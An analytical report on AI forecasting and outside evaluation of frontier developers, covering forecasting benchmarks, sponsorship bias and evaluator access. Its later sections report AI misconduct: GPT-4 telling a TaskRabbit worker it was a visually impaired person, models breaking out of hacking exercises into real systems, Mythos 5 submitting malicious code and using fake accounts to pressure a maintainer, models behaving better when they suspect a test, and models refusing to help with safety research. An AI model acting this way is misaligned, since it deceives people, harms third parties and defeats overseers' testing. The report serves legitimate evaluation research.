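In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own test. The best one, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms.

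Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed this, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter. The superforecasters had last answered the institute's questions in July 2024, mostly working alone and rarely updating their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. The institute estimates statistically how they would do on today's questions, and it admits that these estimates become less reliable with time. Good Judgment also complained that many of the questions were easy to answer from a database, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Some AI forecasters may also copy the market. When GPT-4.5 was given prediction-market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

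Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions as a better one. The AI did about as well as the market, and its written reasoning showed it relied heavily on market prices. The superforecasters had beaten the market. In September 2025, for example, they were certain of a cut while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s percent. But interest rates are one narrow subject, and superforecasters have followed them for years.

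In a series of competitions run by Metaculus, professional human forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season, so the comparison is not stale. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. Neither of the 2026 leads was statistically significant. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the spring data were consistent with anything from a human lead of about 5 points to a bot lead of about 2. In the summer round, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks AI is now close to the best human forecasters, a year after writing that it could not compete with them, though he works with a company that makes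 AI forecasters.

AI forecasters are probably about as good as top humans on ordinary short-term questions, though perhaps not on all of them. The most obvious benefit to a developer is lower cost. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) points out that a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars. An AI forecaster can answer hundreds of questions in the same time.

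A developer could also show its secret test results to an AI forecaster without sharing them outside the company. It would then get the opinion of a skilled forecaster who knows what the developer knows, which is close to what Elga recommends. With human outsiders, the developer has to either trust them with each secret or rephrase it as a hypothetical question.

Developers have two reasons to be careful about relying on forecasts. First, they mostly need conditional forecasts, such as how likely an accident is if they launch compared with if they wait. According to Alexander, when the institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Second, both human and AI superforecasters have kept underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that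 year, shortly before it apparently solved one.

Using more AI forecasters does not necessarily help. A team of all 274 bots in the summer competition lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question, far more than the ten best bots did. Many bots were weak, and those built on the same few models are likely to make the same mistakes. Google DeepMind and xAI also built some of the leading systems on the institute's test, and a developer that uses its own model to judge whether its next model is safe is not getting an outside opinion.

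### From next year's AI to catastrophe

Almost all of these results concern when AI will be able to do something. Timing matters for catastrophe because forecasters who expect dangerous systems too late will also overestimate the time left to prepare. A developer that uses outside forecasts should therefore consider how its plans would change if the systems came years earlier than the median forecaster expects. The results provide very little evidence about whether a developer would lose control of such a system, or whether society could contain the damage. The laboratory trial is the most relevant to those questions because it measured one step towards misuse. Most people expected more danger in that trial than the researchers found.

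More XPT questions come due in 2030 and will provide better evidence. The two groups disagree sharply on one of them. The superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9 per cent.

LEAP may help sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes questions that LEAP asked its panel in the summer of 2026. They cover an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, smaller incidents in which AI does serious harm, losses from cybercrime, and when a major government will restrict the release of a model. Accidents, crime and government action have more in common with a catastrophe than test scores do, and some of the answers will be known within a few years. If the panelists who forecast these questions well also agree about catastrophe, a developer will have a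 much better reason to listen to them than any record provides now.

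## Whether outsiders are freer of bias than developers

The case for giving outsiders heavy weight depends on developers being more biased than their critics. Nobody can measure either group's bias about AI catastrophe directly, because nobody knows the true risk. But in medicine and psychology, researchers have compared people who have a stake in an outcome with people who don't.

### Stakes in medicine and everyday planning

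Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products, much as AI developers test their own models. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95 per cent interval 1.17 to 1.37). They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, though the evidence for this figure was weaker.

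If 60 per cent of independent studies favour a product, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 76 per cent of sponsored studies would favour it, roughly doubling the odds of a favourable result.

Lundh and colleagues could not explain the difference by the usual flaws in method. Sponsored studies assigned patients to treatments as carefully as other studies did, and more often kept patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. Companies may also compare their products with weak treatments, or they may test better products, in which case part of the difference isn't bias.

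The effect persists in recent work. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 prominent trials with at least some company funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of the trials that companies funded alone and in 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. The evidence from surgery is mixed, however. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 surgical studies of the question, of which five found a link and six did not.

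The closest parallel in AI is a developer's safety report on a model it wants to sell, because the developer chooses the tests, runs them and writes the conclusion. For example, the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report sounded more reassuring about the speed-up in research than the private estimates behind it. The parallel is much weaker for a leader's opinion about AI in general, because no sale depends directly on whether he puts the risk by 2100 at 5 or 20 per cent.

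People can also be too hopeful about their own work when no money is involved. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked psychology students when they would hand in their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 55. Even when they assumed that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted only 49 days.

In another of the experiments, 41 students predicted when they would finish a computer assignment. For each student, three observers also predicted when the student would finish. The observers knew the deadline and the student's own prediction. Some also read the student's plans, some read how long similar work had taken the student before, and some read both.

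| | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| Students' predictions | 5.5 |
| Actual time | 6.8 |
| Observers' predictions | 8.5 |

The observers did not share the students' optimism, but they were too pessimistic and no more accurate. Nearly half of them mentioned the student's past record when explaining their predictions, compared with 2 per cent of the students. Averaging the two groups' predictions equally would have given 7.0 days, which is almost free of bias, although individual predictions could still have been far from correct.

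Buehler and colleagues also found that students could correct their own optimism, on average, if they were reminded of their past delays and had to describe how the new assignment might run into the same problems. The reminder alone did not help. Even with both steps, individual predictions were no more accurate, because some students now overestimated how long they would take.

This evidence applies fairly well to a developer's estimate of how long it will take to fix a safety flaw. The developer can look up how long earlier fixes took, and outsiders who know that record may take it more seriously than the team does. The evidence applies poorly to estimates of catastrophe risk, because there is no record of earlier attempts to build superintelligence safely.

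### Estimates by people inside and outside the companies

The largest survey that recorded affiliation found no difference between industry and academic researchers in their estimates of the danger from AI. If financial stakes made people play down the danger, the industry estimates should have been lower. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the survey, which questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had recently published in leading AI venues. An earlier version of the paper (2024) gives the median chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power as 5 per cent in both groups.

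The median researcher in industry gave a 12.75 per cent chance that machines better than people at every task would have extremely good effects, and the median academic gave 10 per cent. Both gave a 5 per cent chance of extremely bad effects.

This is only a rough comparison of insiders and outsiders. "Industry" covers every kind of company, and most of these researchers could not have built a frontier system. People in industry were also less likely to answer the survey. If those who didn't answer were less worried than those who did, the true median in industry would be lower.

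*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in the panel's early surveys. The differences between groups were small and rarely statistically significant, but the questions were about AI's progress and adoption, not catastrophe.

The leaders of AI companies have often given higher figures than the typical researcher. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes several of them, along with Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist at the University of Montreal. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists other well-known estimates and warns that many have no date and that people define "doom" differently. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds the Metaculus forecast as of March 2026. The table compares some of these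 with figures from earlier sections.

| Who | Position | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Then chief AI scientist at Meta | Effectively zero | Existential catastrophe |
| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation |
| Shane Legg | Co-founder of Google DeepMind | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI |
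| Evan Hubinger | Alignment lead at Anthropic | Above 10% | AI kills everyone within ten years |
| Yoshua Bengio | Academic | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Independent researcher | Above 95% | "Doom" |
| Metaculus forecasters | Mostly outsiders | About 3% | AI wipes out all or nearly all of humanity by 2100 |
| XPT superforecasters | Outsiders | 0.38% | AI causes extinction by 2100 |

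The insiders' figures are not consistently lower than the outsiders'. But the table lists people whose statements attracted attention, and a leader who thinks the risk is 1 per cent has less reason to announce it. So the table can't show what the typical executive believes.

Leaders and outside experts may also disagree less about the danger of powerful AI than about how soon it will arrive. In early summer 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel for the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median expert said 2 per cent if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and 10 per cent if it progressed fast enough to match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. According to Murphy and colleagues, company leaders were predicting human-level or superhuman AI by dates ranging from 2026 to 2029,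 whereas the average expert on the panel had given the fast scenario a 23 per cent chance. An expert who came to share the leaders' view of the pace would thus give a figure at the bottom of Amodei's range.

### Why leaders who see a high risk keep building

Several leaders of AI companies call AI extremely dangerous and continue to build it. Self-serving optimism alone can't explain this, because it would lead them to call AI safe.

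Developers may sincerely be worried about AI. Altman, Legg and Musk all spoke about it before they had a powerful model to sell. Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in February 2015, months before OpenAI's launch. Legg gave his range in 2011, when DeepMind was a small start-up, and Musk called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation in 2017, six years before he founded xAI.

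Those dates also count against the theory, which Trent holds about Anthropic, that such warnings are advertising. A warning that AI could end the world suggests that the company's products are powerful. It may also win regulators' trust or encourage rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A company with these motives would describe future AI as terrifying and its current model as safe. But an honest company would do the same if it feared future systems and its current model was safe, so the two can't be distinguished by this pattern alone. Advertising could also affect how often leaders repeat a warning they believe.

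Selection may work differently from how supporters of giving outsiders heavy weight assume. People join frontier developers partly because they expect AI to become extremely powerful. That belief lets them imagine both better and worse outcomes, whereas someone who expects AI to be an ordinary technology has little reason to fear it or devote a career to it. Some people also join because they are worried and want to work on safety where the models are built. A company could therefore be full of people who give high estimates of the danger but are still more hopeful than equally well-informed people who stayed away.

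Finally, leaders may trust their own company more than its rivals, and this trust drives the race in Tan's model. Suppose a leader puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent if his company leads and 25 per cent if it stops, while an unbiased judge would put both at 22 per cent. His estimate of the overall risk would seem reasonable, but bias would lead him to believe that stopping raises the risk by five percentage points.

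### What outsiders stand to gain

Outsiders rarely earn money from a launch, but some depend on the companies in other ways. Technology companies fund much of the academic research on computing, which *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares to the tobacco industry's earlier funding of science. The comparison is a reason to ask academics who pays them, but it doesn't show that funded researchers give lower estimates of the risk from AI. Academics and people in industry had equal medians in Grace and colleagues' survey, which suggests that any such effect is small or affects both groups equally.

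Evaluators need developers' permission to see unreleased models. METR has held back from making unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend. This is partly good practice, since an evaluator that published weak accusations would deserve to lose credibility. But if a developer can end the relationship at any time, the evaluator has more reason to drop doubtful criticism than equally doubtful praise.

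Many outside researchers could also work for a developer one day, and some have moved. Two signatories of the 2024 open letter on AI companies' secrecy now work at Anthropic, and Christiano has joined OpenAI's board. His case is mildly reassuring, because the appointment did not obviously make him more optimistic. *The AI Risk Spectrum* repeats the 46 per cent chance of doom that he gave in 2023, and after joining the board he put the chance of disaster at 50 per cent if companies proceed as fast as they can. However, the two questions differ, and he is only one person.

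Governments also have mixed motives, because they want to protect the public but also want AI companies to invest in their countries. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day, partly to find uses for AI in public services. An institute's scientists can still report honestly, but ministers have a reason to prefer that they don't embarrass a partner.

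Concern for reputation can push outsiders towards overstating or understating the risks of AI. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exercise argued that people who work on AI safety have more to lose by changing their minds than superforecasters do. They may be among the most important people in history if their fears are right, but have spent their careers on a mistake if not. The reader thought superforecasters could raise an estimate from 0.1 to 2 per cent with little personal harm. A public sceptic known for calling fears of AI exaggerated, however, would lose standing by admitting that the alarmists had a point, just as Yudkowsky would by deciding that he had been wrong for twenty years.

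### Who chooses to give an opinion

The largest differences among outsiders may come from who takes an interest in AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance of AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40 and 60 per cent. The median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5 per cent. Some of the gap may come from the question's wording, the form of the answers or the two years of AI progress in between, but few people who think the danger is negligible would attend such an event.

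Thinking more about AI seems to have a much smaller effect among researchers. Those who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median 9 per cent chance of extinction, compared with 5 per cent among those who had thought little. Grace and colleagues say they can't tell whether thinking about the subject makes people worry or the reverse.

One of their tables appears to show a far larger difference, but the figures for good and bad outcomes among those who had thought a lot were probably swapped. The table shows 71 per cent of that group giving more than a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34 per cent of those who had thought little. Another table gives the first group's median for that outcome as 5 per cent, which is impossible if 71 per cent of them answered above 10. If the figures were swapped, the correct comparison is 41 per cent with 34.

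A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's XPT announcement suggested that the tournament also selected participants by personality. Superforecasters were used to spending months on forecasts, but agreeing to do so was odd for a busy academic. The experts who accepted may have been unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. The institute could test this by giving participants a personality questionnaire.

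### Whether outsiders make the same mistakes

Different outside groups may hold related opinions, and their combined view deserves less weight if they share errors. Much of the money behind the best-known estimates comes from a few sources. The Musk Foundation and the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risks, paid for the XPT. Open Philanthropy paid for the survey by Grace and colleagues and for the 2023 follow-up to the XPT, and it funded LEAP together with the donor Craig Falls. Some of this money comes from people with stakes in developers. Musk founded xAI the year after the XPT, and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main backer, has invested in Anthropic.

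Unlike sponsors of drug trials, funders of forecasting research have not mostly got the results they would like. Two funders that worry about existential risk paid for the tournament that produced the superforecasters' figure of 0.38 per cent. Narayanan, a prominent critic of such probabilities, co-wrote the LEAP paper. Funders probably have more influence over which questions researchers ask and whom they invite than over the results. In the clearest case, the 2023 exercise, staff at the organisation that paid for it helped to choose the participants on one side of the debate.

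Outsiders also draw on some of the same information as developers, including developers' own public statements. When LEAP asked whether AI would help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, the experts who thought it likely most often cited a January 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one. If Google DeepMind treated those experts' forecasts as independent support for its chief executive's view, it would partly be counting his opinion twice.

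In the same survey, every category of expert, the superforecasters and the public gave broadly similar answers. The median expert put AI's chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 10 per cent, and it solved one in 2026. Events given a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten, so this result alone proves little. But the experts and superforecasters in the XPT had also underestimated AI on all four of the tests described earlier, so underestimating AI looks like an error that outsiders share.

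Outsiders do not simply copy each other, but people can disagree widely and still all be wrong in the same direction. Murphy and colleagues calculated that 51 per cent of the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. But if one person expects an advance in 2040 and another in 2070, and it happens in 2027, the average of their forecasts is still too late.

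Social circles can prolong such errors. Both groups in the 2023 exercise expected to learn a lot from whether people like themselves changed their minds. That is sensible if those peers look at new evidence, but if each is waiting for the others, a whole group can keep a mistaken estimate for years.

### How large a correction the evidence supports

The evidence for bias inside companies is strongest for judgements about their own products, which tend to be too reassuring. Across medicine, sponsorship roughly doubles the odds of a favourable result, assuming that 60 per cent of independent studies are favourable. In the most cited trials, the odds are nearly three times as high when companies provide all the funding as when funding is mixed. If a similar shift applied to a developer's estimate that its next model has a 1 per cent chance of causing serious harm, the corrected figure would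 be between 2 and 3 per cent. The analogy is loose, because the odds that a study favours a drug are not the odds of an accident, but it suggests an error of about 0.3 to 0.5 in base-10 log odds. That is enough to matter but much too small to justify ignoring what the developer knows.

There is no good evidence that insiders estimate a lower risk of catastrophe from AI as a whole than outsiders do. Researchers in industry and academia gave the same median, and several company leaders are far more worried than the superforecasters. Leaders who put the risk at 20 per cent therefore shouldn't raise their estimate just because they work for a developer. They also have no reason to treat a superforecaster's 0.38 per cent or a campaigner's 95 per cent as neutral. The 19-fold difference in odds between the Harvard audience and AI researchers is much larger than any effect of sponsorship measured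 in medicine.

Comparing developers' employees with outsiders can't separate the effect of working for a developer from the effect of who chooses to work there. Asking the same researchers for their estimates before they join a company, a year after they join and after they leave would help separate the two. Leaders could also state separately how dangerous they think AI would be in their own hands and in their rivals', which would show how many of them think their own company is the safest.

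## What outsiders found when developers let them in, and what developers did

Before OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked forecasters how the launch might affect competition between AI companies, and it let an outside research group test the model for dangerous abilities. It reported both exercises in the model's system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and risks.

### GPT-4's forecasters and testers

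OpenAI picked its forecasters for their records in forecasting competitions. It asked them how the timing of the launch, the publicity and the way it sold the model would affect "acceleration risk", which includes the danger that companies would race one another and let safety standards slip. They predicted that waiting another six months and launching more quietly than with GPT-3 would each reduce this risk.

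OpenAI had already spent six months on safety research and testing, partly because of the same concern. It began working on its launch plan in early August 2022 and launched about seven months later. The system card records no additional six-month delay. OpenAI also doubted the advice on publicity, because recent launches had shown that staying quiet may achieve little when people can easily try a new ability themselves.

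OpenAI may have had good reasons not to wait. But readers can't tell how much weight it gave the forecasters, because the system card omits both the size of the effect they predicted and the size that would have justified a delay. The forecasters' lack of access was a poor reason to discount them on this question, because they were predicting how other companies would react, and OpenAI had no inside information about those companies either.

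The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit that Christiano founded, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, write out its reasoning and hand work to copies of itself. In one task, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website, to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it was a person with poor eyesight.

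ARC found the versions of GPT-4 it tested ineffective at replicating themselves. But it could not train them further for the task, and it never had the version that OpenAI launched, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. In the system card, published on the day of the launch, OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to test the final version, and do its own training, before anyone could make a reliable judgement. GPT-4 never escaped human control as far as anyone knows, but OpenAI launched it without that testing.

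### What each kind of access can show

Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need white-box access to a model and details of how the developer built and tested it, not just the ability to ask it questions.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains why such access matters. If a model completes a dangerous task, the evaluator knows it can do at least that much, but if it fails, she may just not have found the right way to use it. In one test of hacking skills, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of the software flaws of one common type. When another team then gave it better tools, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

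| What the evaluator can use | What she can conclude | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | It can do at least what it did in her tests | What it could do without its safeguards, or what unreleased models can do |
| An early version | The same, before the launch | Whether the final version is more capable |
| A model without safeguards, and its full written reasoning | What it might do if the safeguards failed, and how it explains its actions | Whether the written reasoning is complete and honest |
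| Further training of the model | Whether it has abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out | Whether it has abilities that nobody knows how to train for |
| Internal documents and staff | Whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusions | What the developer overlooked or didn't share |

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a failed attempt to find an ability is not strong evidence that the ability is absent. The strength of the evidence depends on how good the attempt was. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model has a dangerous ability. If a test would reveal the ability half the time when it is present, finding nothing should lower that chance to about 5 per cent. If training the model further let the evaluator reveal it nine times in ten, the chance should fall to about 1 per cent. But nobody knows these detection rates for a new kind of model,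 so neither the developer nor the evaluator can say exactly how much finding nothing should lower the chance.

They are more hopeful about evaluating the risk of misuse than the risk that a model will act against its developer's wishes. For misuse, evaluators have to be better than attackers at getting dangerous help from a model. A developer can give evaluators an advantage by letting them use a version without safety training, provided that nobody steals it. A model that acts on its own may have abilities that its evaluators never discover, and it may deliberately do badly on a test. It could also do harm inside the company before any outsider tests it.

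Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, so they belong to a group that was already very worried about AI. But their example of the hacking test doesn't depend on that worry, and anyone can check it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

By 2025, Anthropic was letting METR, which grew out of ARC's testing team, examine the company's arguments for the safety of its models. METR read both the public and full drafts of Anthropic's report for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Checking a developer's case takes an evaluator less time than making one, but it lets the developer decide what the case covers.

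METR (2026) next reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work or systems. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, it thought the model might have behaved well in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. METR also knew of some minor bad behaviour that those tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

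Later events supported that suspicion about the tests. In August 2026, while gathering records to share with METR for another outside investigation, Anthropic found some that it had missed in an earlier search. They showed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside organisations' systems in January, during a hacking exercise that was supposed to have no internet connection. The break-in had happened before METR wrote its review, and Anthropic had not noticed it. The version involved was not the one on sale, and the incident was nowhere near a catastrophe, so METR's overall conclusion may still have been right.

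METR's review of a different question, whether Opus 4.6 could automate research, shows what an evaluator can learn from internal documents. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low, based mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

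METR obtained the questions and a summary of how Anthropic had followed up on the answers. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so an employee who saw a 40 per cent chance would have given the same answer as one who saw no chance. Five of the 16 at first chose something higher. After Anthropic contacted them, four gave an answer below 50 per cent. The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted that person among those who thought the model fell short.

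METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five. But the company had followed up only on the alarming answers, so it could correct overestimates of the risk but not underestimates. Employees were also told, in the survey's title and introduction, that their answers would help decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold.

METR (2026) found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion. METR relied on its own tests and on the public having used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. With only Anthropic's report to go on, METR would probably have disagreed. A developer doesn't have months of public use to point to before a launch, so an outsider who reviewed the same report then might well have told Anthropic that it had not made its case.

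METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the fifth employee and updated its review on that basis. It also recommended a larger survey with an option below 1 per cent, and measurements that would show earlier whether AI was speeding up research. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic sent the supporting documents on 6 March and METR finished the review in late April. The review therefore could not have affected the launch, but it could improve the next risk report.

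### The attack during a British safety test

The most serious recent finding came by accident from a July 2026 test in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well new models could hack. AISI gave the models internet access and switched off some of their safety filters because it wanted to know what they could do if someone misused them, according to its *Incident Report*. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

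In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. The institute has since tightened the security and monitoring of its tests. An evaluator with access to a powerful model can itself put the public at risk, so developers have a legitimate reason to be careful about whom they let in.

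During the attack, Mythos 5 had written that the maintainer was a simulated character. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this explained the attack. On long tasks, a model works from a written summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with another program imitating the internet, or asked it about the maintainer.

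After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But it still attacked in every run, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. So if the model's answers show what it believed, a false belief about the maintainer can't fully explain the attacks.

AISI also ran eight models through 100 invented hacking exercises to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

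| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it tried |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

A single developer would find such a comparison hard to make, because it doesn't normally have access to a rival's models with their safeguards off and their full reasoning visible. However, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89 per cent of its runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so its results may not show how it would behave on a real network. Opus 4.8 often ran out of room for its working notes before it could finish, and might otherwise have attacked more often.

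### What Anthropic knew and what it changed

Anthropic knew about part of the problem. It had described milder forms of this behaviour in earlier system cards, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents of its own in which models had broken into real systems. But it had underestimated how serious the problem was. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, but in AISI's exercises Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code more than seven times as often. Both results could be accurate, because Anthropic's rating covered many kinds of behaviour and AISI's exercises covered only one. Even so, Anthropic's tests had missed a large difference in an important kind of behaviour.

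Anthropic's first explanation was also too favourable to its models. In July, it described its three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that explanation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue the task, and that it relied too heavily on what they wrote about themselves. AISI reached much the same view of its own incident, but the two organisations were sharing findings by then, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

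Anthropic has since added pre-release tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model can solve only by going outside its instructions. It has also introduced more monitoring and set requirements for outside partners that test its models without safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) presents the changes as a response to both its own incidents and AISI's, so AISI's finding was not the only cause. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) shows that the company's first public response, in August, was a much vaguer call for a broader conversation about how to evaluate AI agents safely.

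XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why the newer models behaved better. Anthropic thinks better training probably helps explain why they attack less. It found in its training records that adding training on good behaviour reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. Järviniemi and colleagues think the newer models may instead be better at noticing when they are being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2 per cent of its runs, and the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often.

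A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer in testing than it is. Suppose a model attacks in 0.3 per cent of test runs, suspects a test in 95 per cent of them (an invented figure), and never attacks when it suspects one. It then attacks in 6 per cent of the runs where it suspects nothing, which are the runs that resemble ordinary use.

This dispute partly supports those who would give outsiders little weight. Anthropic could examine the training and AISI could not, as Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge, so the company had relevant evidence its critics lacked. But that evidence doesn't settle the dispute, because Anthropic also measured the improvement in tests and, like AISI, warns that its results may not carry over to the real world. Better access would help AISI judge the training, but it wouldn't show how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect it is being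 tested.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models, including an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, although the Opus 4.5 version and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with the research. Such a result should reassure a developer less if the model can tell that it is being tested.

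### The terms on which outsiders get in

Developers still decide whether most of these investigations happen. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, can request outside reviews of the company's risk reports but had not requested one for the August 2026 report. METR reviewed parts of that report by agreement with Anthropic.

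These reviews vary greatly in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight because they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. AISI investigated Mythos 5 for nearly three months. Evaluators who had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not have done a similar investigation before its launch.

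Developers also have some control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's reviews of its risk reports or removed passages from them. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic removed nothing from theirs and that none of their conclusions changed. The four companies in METR's study of early 2026 had no editorial control except over non-public facts, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR now states in its reports whether a company has removed anything important to the conclusions.

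A veto over publication harms the public's judgement more than the developer's own. METR gave each of the four companies a private report, so a company that blocked publication would still have known what METR had found. The developer's judgement suffers only if the evaluator also softens her private findings for fear of not being invited back.

Terms of access have improved since the summer's incidents. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigate how its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the results. In October, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents, and OpenAI said it had since extended its monitoring.

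Anthropic went further that month and gave METR researchers the same access to internal systems as employees, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). Anthropic agreed to let employees share confidential information for METR's investigation of the company's own four incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also promised to show the hidden passages to some outside reviewers and ask whether it was right to hide them. The company could decline to renew these promises.

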